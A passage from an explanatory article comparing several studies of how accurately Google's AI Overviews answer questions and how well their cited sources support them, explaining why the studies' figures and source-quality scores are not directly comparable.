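The first change would best help explain Oumi's result. If the supported share fell from 89% to about 70%, short passages would explain most of the difference. Something else, such as the questions or HallOumi++, would have to explain it if the share stayed above 85%. Links to whole pages have no passage to check, so a fair version would use only overviews that would have passed Oumi's filter.

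Researchers who have to download the cited pages again will find that some have changed. Before trying a different method, they should repeat the original check on the new copies, so that they don't attribute differences caused by the changed pages to the new method.

Outsiders can't do the same with Oumi's test, but Oumi could check its own saved overviews and pages with Washington University's method.

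### Comparisons that can mislead

Some similar figures measure different things. At Washington University, 41.9% of overviews were fully supported, and in Oumi's test 39% were correct and fully supported. These figures are close by coincidence. For an overview to count in the Washington University test, Grok had to judge about 13 facts supported. In Oumi's test, HallOumi++ had to judge about three sentences supported, and the answer also had to be correct.

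Oumi's 91% and Northwestern's 54.2% are both called accuracy, but Oumi's figure is a share of answers and Northwestern's is a share of points. An overview with no false statements could still lose most of its points in Northwestern's test by leaving out advice that the physicians wanted. Comparing the two figures directly would greatly exaggerate how much worse Google is at health questions.

Agnoli and colleagues compare their uncorrected 47.1% with Oumi's 67% and say that Oumi used the same judge, the HallOumi classifier. Webb writes that Oumi used HallOumi++, so part of the 20-point gap may come from the different model. The corrected 56.7% is a better figure to use, and its margin of error includes 67%. The two results may therefore be compatible, even though they concern different questions and amounts of text.

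The three tests used different methods, so the unsupported shares they found (33% in February, 11% in spring and 43% in September) don't show whether overviews got better or worse over time. Only repeating a test with the same method could show that.

### Whether overviews cite better pages than ordinary search

The two university studies also seem to differ on the quality of Google's sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* gives each site a credibility score from 0 to 1, based on ratings by experts and members of the public. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.4. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all links on the first page of results. In the Northwestern study, ordinary results scored higher than pages cited in overviews on four of six criteria, such as whether a page discloses its funding or has a qualified author or reviewer.

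Much of this disagreement comes from the teams' choice of ordinary results. Washington University used first-page links, including many from social media that lowered the average, while Northwestern used only the top five results. When the Washington University researchers also used only the top five, the average scores were almost the same, at 0.740 for ordinary results and 0.734 for overviews. The first result scored 0.777, higher than the overview's sources at 0.740.

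The differences in the Northwestern study were also small. The overviews cited more commercial health sites, such as WebMD and Healthline, while ordinary search results included more pages from the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. Someone who reads only the first few ordinary results would probably see sources about as good as those in an overview, or slightly better.
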